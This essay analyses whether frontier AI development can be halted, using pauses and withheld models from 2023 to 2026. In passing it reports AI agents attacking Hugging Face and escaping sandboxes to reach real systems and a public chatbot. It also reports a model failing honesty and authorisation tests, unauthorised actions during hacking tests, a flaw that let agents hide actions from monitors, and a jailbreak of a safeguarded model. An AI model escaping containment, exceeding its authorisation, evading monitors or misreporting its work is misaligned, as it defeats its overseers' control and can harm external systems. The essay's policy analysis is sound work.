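Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain government could halt frontier AI development, and a 5 per cent chance that it would do so this year if it could. If the year passes without a halt, our estimate that it has the power should fall only to just under 49 per cent. If there had instead been an 80 per cent chance that a government with that power would use it this year, perhaps because it had publicly promised to, the estimate should fall to 17 per cent.

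Failed attempts are much more informative than years without an attempt. To count as an attempt, an action should at least have had a stated goal, been ordered by someone with the authority to do so, and continued after the first obstacle. An open letter is an attempt to persuade others, so its failure shows that the signatories lacked influence, but not what the recipients could do. Amodei's "we would stop" describes a power that Anthropic has not tried to use.

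### Claims that change what they describe

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of an AI race can change the outcome, because developers hear it and may act on it. They do so in the assurance game, where each side prefers to pause if the other probably will. Opposite forecasts can therefore be equally accurate. Suppose both developers trust the same forecaster. They will both race if she announces a 10 per cent chance of a joint pause, and both pause if she announces 90 per cent. Her score is an excellent 0.01 in either case, and neither outcome shows that the other was impossible.

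A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. A government that believes a warning about an unstoppable race may pass a law that stops the race, and the warning would then look mistaken.

Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting forecasts privately and publishing them only after the event. They can also ask how one company would respond to another, instead of asking whether there will be a pause, which depends on what everyone believes about everyone else. For example, they could ask, "If OpenAI stopped tomorrow and let inspectors confirm it, would Google stop within three months?" The answer depends much less on how likely people think OpenAI is to stop. Google's directors could answer in private today, and their answer would be better evidence about a joint pause than another year in which neither company stopped.

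## What happened when AI developers slowed down, 2023 to 2026

No frontier developer has stopped for a year, so nobody has been able to run the removal test properly. But since 2023, companies have paused parts of their training and held back finished models, and the US government has taken two models off the market. The table lists these episodes and one appeal for a pause that no company answered.

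| Episode | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nothing | The signatories asked for six months | All training |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | About two months, until a successor with more safeguards came out | Training, and use by selected companies |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All customers' access | 18 days | Anthropic's other models |
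| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Smaller training runs |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Other training |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days at most | ChatGPT and other products |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, October 2026 | A planned release | Until a successor came out on 17 November | Release of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol |
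| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Pre-training of a new model | At least six weeks | Other work |

The Epoch index would probably show a halt only if the whole frontier stopped for about six months, and these episodes stopped only part of the work at one or two companies. Most of the useful evidence is in the dates and in what rivals did.

### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. No leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July, Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI.

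Yet the best released model did not improve in those six months. GPT-4 kept first place on the Epoch index for 352 days, nearly twice as long as the proposed pause. Sam Altman also said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI's rivals were working hard to catch up, but someone who looked only at the index might think that everyone had obeyed the letter.

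The letter's failure does not prove that the laboratories were unable to stop, because some may have seen no point in stopping. Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, but he calls today's models a "gold mine" of insight, so that reason for not stopping no longer applies.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release broadly. It gave the model only to a select group of companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). That month Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it too.

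GPT-5.5 was open to the public, and in June Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) cited it as an example of a widely available model that could find certain software flaws. So a competitor matched the withheld model on this test within about a month and sold its own model to ordinary customers.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. If a training run takes about three months, as Ho estimates, OpenAI had done most of the work before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This looks like multiple discovery by two companies at about the same stage. It supports Amodei's "nearly as fast" claim, but only for one ability and one pair of companies. Anthropic also withheld a product while it kept training models. OpenAI might have been slower if Anthropic had left the field a year earlier and published nothing after that.

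Withholding the model still had some effect. The companies in Project Glasswing had a few weeks' head start. Hackers who wanted to use GPT-5.5 also had to get past its safeguards, which OpenAI says it had been strengthening with each launch since February. Developers of open models took longer to catch up, as GLM-5.2's results in the same attack showed.

### The government takes Claude Fable 5 off the market

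In early June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Mythos 5 was the successor to Mythos Preview. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

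The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the warning came from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers of computing power. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and said it exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak, though the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government has not published its evidence.

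Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and customers began regaining access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for approved American organisations. Neither side has explained what technical changes, if any, persuaded the department.

This stopped the use of two finished models. Anthropic could still train others, though its research may have slowed because its foreign employees lost access to its best models. Even so, it expanded what Washington has shown it can do under existing law. The government used export controls, whose clearest purpose is to restrict foreign buyers, to take an American product away from American customers within hours. It also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed, so for part of June the government was restricting the newest models of the two leading developers.

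Anthropic complained that the same standard, if the government applied it to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. A government that could do this would have considerable power over AI development. Nobody knows whether that power would survive in court, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. Earlier in the year, the company had sued when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge paused that designation, but an appeals court refused to do so in a separate case.

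IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports that investors and technology executives warned that the suspension gave Chinese developers a vital chance to catch up. It may have sent them some customers. But the suspension lasted 18 days, less than a tenth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, and Anthropic's researchers kept working during it. Chinese developers who wanted to train their models on Fable's answers also could not get any while it was offline.

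### The summer pauses

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's statement of 18 August, said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

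OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down. Its unreleased model Astra, which had taken no part in the attack, seemed likely to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had already promised in the framework to pause development at that point. OpenAI therefore kept a promise that did not depend on its rivals, six months after Anthropic had dropped a similar one on the grounds that rivals might carry on. However, a two-week pause is weak evidence that the company would keep such a promise if it required a much longer one.

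Fortune calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI says it also paused its employees' access to a model that worked on tasks for long periods and kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. It later restored limited access.

The permanent safeguards could slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing power those models need while running. If all its computing went on such work, OpenAI would need 1.2 times as much to get the same results. At the worldwide growth rate, with computing power doubling every seven months, that increase would take nearly two months. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything, but unlike a pause,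 it continues for as long as the monitoring rule does.

Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer. It had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models escaped a badly isolated test environment and reached real systems. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and suspended non-essential training. Anthropic says it paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks.

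Because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at about the same time, neither is a good comparison for the other. If both lost two weeks, the gap between them would stay the same, and an analyst might conclude that slowing down had not set either company back.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited group of organisations. It had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The held-back run, which had resumed six days earlier, was for future versions of Astra, so any delay from the pause would appear in later models rather than in this one.

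### September, and a model OpenAI never released

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web for information about a person. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company said it would resume once it had fixed the gap and tested its defences further. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months.

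The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI did not say so publicly until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed that it was still paused. The company said the pause lasted 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, but that count starts with the incident. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, so its most capable models were all idle for between six and 11 days.

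OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and moved between systems until they reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use. When discussing the 2023 letter, Amodei asked what anyone would do with the extra time. These results answer his question, at least for a pause of about a week.

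Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, on 30 September. Both did so during OpenAI's pause, but neither company can have built its model in response to it. The releases show that two rivals did not hold back finished products out of solidarity or caution. We would need their internal schedules to know whether the pause changed how fast they trained.

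Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its most capable new model. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. The company continued to compete with a cheaper model, which it upgraded to GPT-6.1 Sol at its DevDay event, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

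GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released the old one. By then OpenAI had lost ground. At the highest settings, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The first Astra scored about 57, and the new one scored 62, which put OpenAI second. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims first place on some other tests, including one of multistep professional work, where it says Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5 per cent of the cost.

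Those scores suggest that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did little to hold back the best released models. If it would have been the best model in the world in October, the public waited at most several weeks for that level of capability, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. There was no delay if it would have been only slightly better than the models already on sale. OpenAI did not publish the model's scores, so outsiders cannot tell which is true.

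OpenAI could bear the loss. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's example is evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible to hold back a flagship model for a few weeks. Going a year without one would be a much harder test of whether a developer can withstand competition.

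Anthropic's delayed training run is too recent to judge, since its effect may not reach customers until well into 2027.

### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safeguard?

When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee.

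Within three weeks of one company adopting a safeguard, its main competitors had promised something similar. This looks like the Race to the Top, but the steering test counts only adoption, and by December companies had adopted much less than they had promised. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The nearest public equivalent at OpenAI was a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks. They published results on 22 October, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the repairs.

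OpenAI gained little publicity from that review, and a company that lets outsiders publish such findings is accepting some disadvantage for the sake of safety. But both groups had already studied the Hugging Face attack and reported on it in August, before Amodei's essay, so OpenAI was already letting outside investigators in when Anthropic proposed that everyone should.

The Accord is even weaker evidence. The companies signed it at the request of a president who can withhold licences and contracts, so they were not simply copying a competitor. An outside auditor may also have far less access than an embedded evaluator. The auditor might only read a firm's safety documents once a year, while an evaluator with an employee's access could see problems during a training run. The test in the previous section is met only if most of Anthropic's rivals give evaluators that level of access by September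 2027 without a law requiring it.

In his November essay, Amodei asks for such a law, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes "to formalize" them over time. If Congress passed the proposal, Anthropic would have influenced its rivals through the government rather than by recruiting them. The law would also make the original test impossible to complete, because rivals would no longer be free to refuse.

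The third step of the September plan was coordination with China. After a summit between Trump and Xi that month, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei applauded the channel. It could prevent a misunderstanding if an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other, but it doesn't require either government to slow AI development. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them an AI dialogue. In November, the United States tightened its chip controls.

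### Did the incidents do the steering?

The companies may all have been reacting to the same frightening events rather than following Anthropic. Amodei gives the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. A source told Axios that the attack started a broader change in how the laboratories thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta had also reported models escaping their test environments, and the AI Security Institute had documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests.

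This explains the summer pauses well. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down soon after finding problems in their own systems. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring, while Anthropic moved engineers. OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were "a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said in the same announcement that the attack had shown how urgent they were.

A shared scare explains the evaluators less well, because it could lead companies to adopt many different safeguards, and OpenAI promised the one Anthropic had just announced. Suppose we start with even odds that Anthropic's example made a difference. If OpenAI had a 60 per cent chance of making the pledge in response to the example and a 30 per cent chance of making it because of the incidents alone, the pledge should raise our estimate to 67 per cent. These figures are guesses, and the 30 per cent should perhaps be higher, since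 METR and Redwood were already working with OpenAI, so the pledge is modest evidence of influence.

Both explanations can be partly true. The incidents may have made companies want to do something about safety, and Anthropic may have given them a proposal at the right moment. Looking at Chinese developers could help separate the two. They could read about the same incidents but had less reason to please an American president or compete for American recruits. If they also brought in embedded evaluators, Anthropic's influence on recruitment could hardly explain why.

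### Which readings the episodes can test

The episodes count most clearly against the claim that competition prevents any single company from slowing down at all, which is a stronger claim than any of the nine readings. OpenAI paused training twice and held back a flagship without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic also paused some training. Both companies chose to slow their own work, which doesn't show that either could slow the others.

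These cases only weakly support reading 1, that no developer can halt the frontier alone. Rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI paused, but they had already trained those models. Testing reading 5, that no developer alone can delay progress by more than a year, would require a far longer pause. The Mythos case suggests that a close competitor can match at least one important ability within weeks. That makes a long delay less likely if the competitor doesn't rely on the leader.

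The Fable 5 suspension is relevant to the readings about actors of any kind because the US government showed that it can block the release or sale of a frontier model and use that power to ask for safeguards. The suspension does not refute reading 7, that no single actor can ensure progress with the safeguards it wants, because Anthropic could have responded by selling nothing. It also does not settle readings 3 and 6, about halting or seriously delaying progress, because the order did not cover training.

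If GPT-6.1 Astra would have been the best model available in October, its cancellation counts against reading 8, that no developer would ever make any difference by stopping. This holds even if the difference lasted only a few weeks.

The record cannot settle readings 2 and 4, which concern groups, because no group of developers or governments has tried together to stop frontier AI development. The summer pauses overlapped, but there was no known agreement between the companies. For the same reason, the record cannot settle reading 9, that groups able to stop or greatly delay AI are unwilling to. OpenAI and Anthropic have each been willing to give up some weeks of work, and both have said they want a slower pace, but neither has had to decide whether to sign an enforceable agreement that would delay its work by a year.
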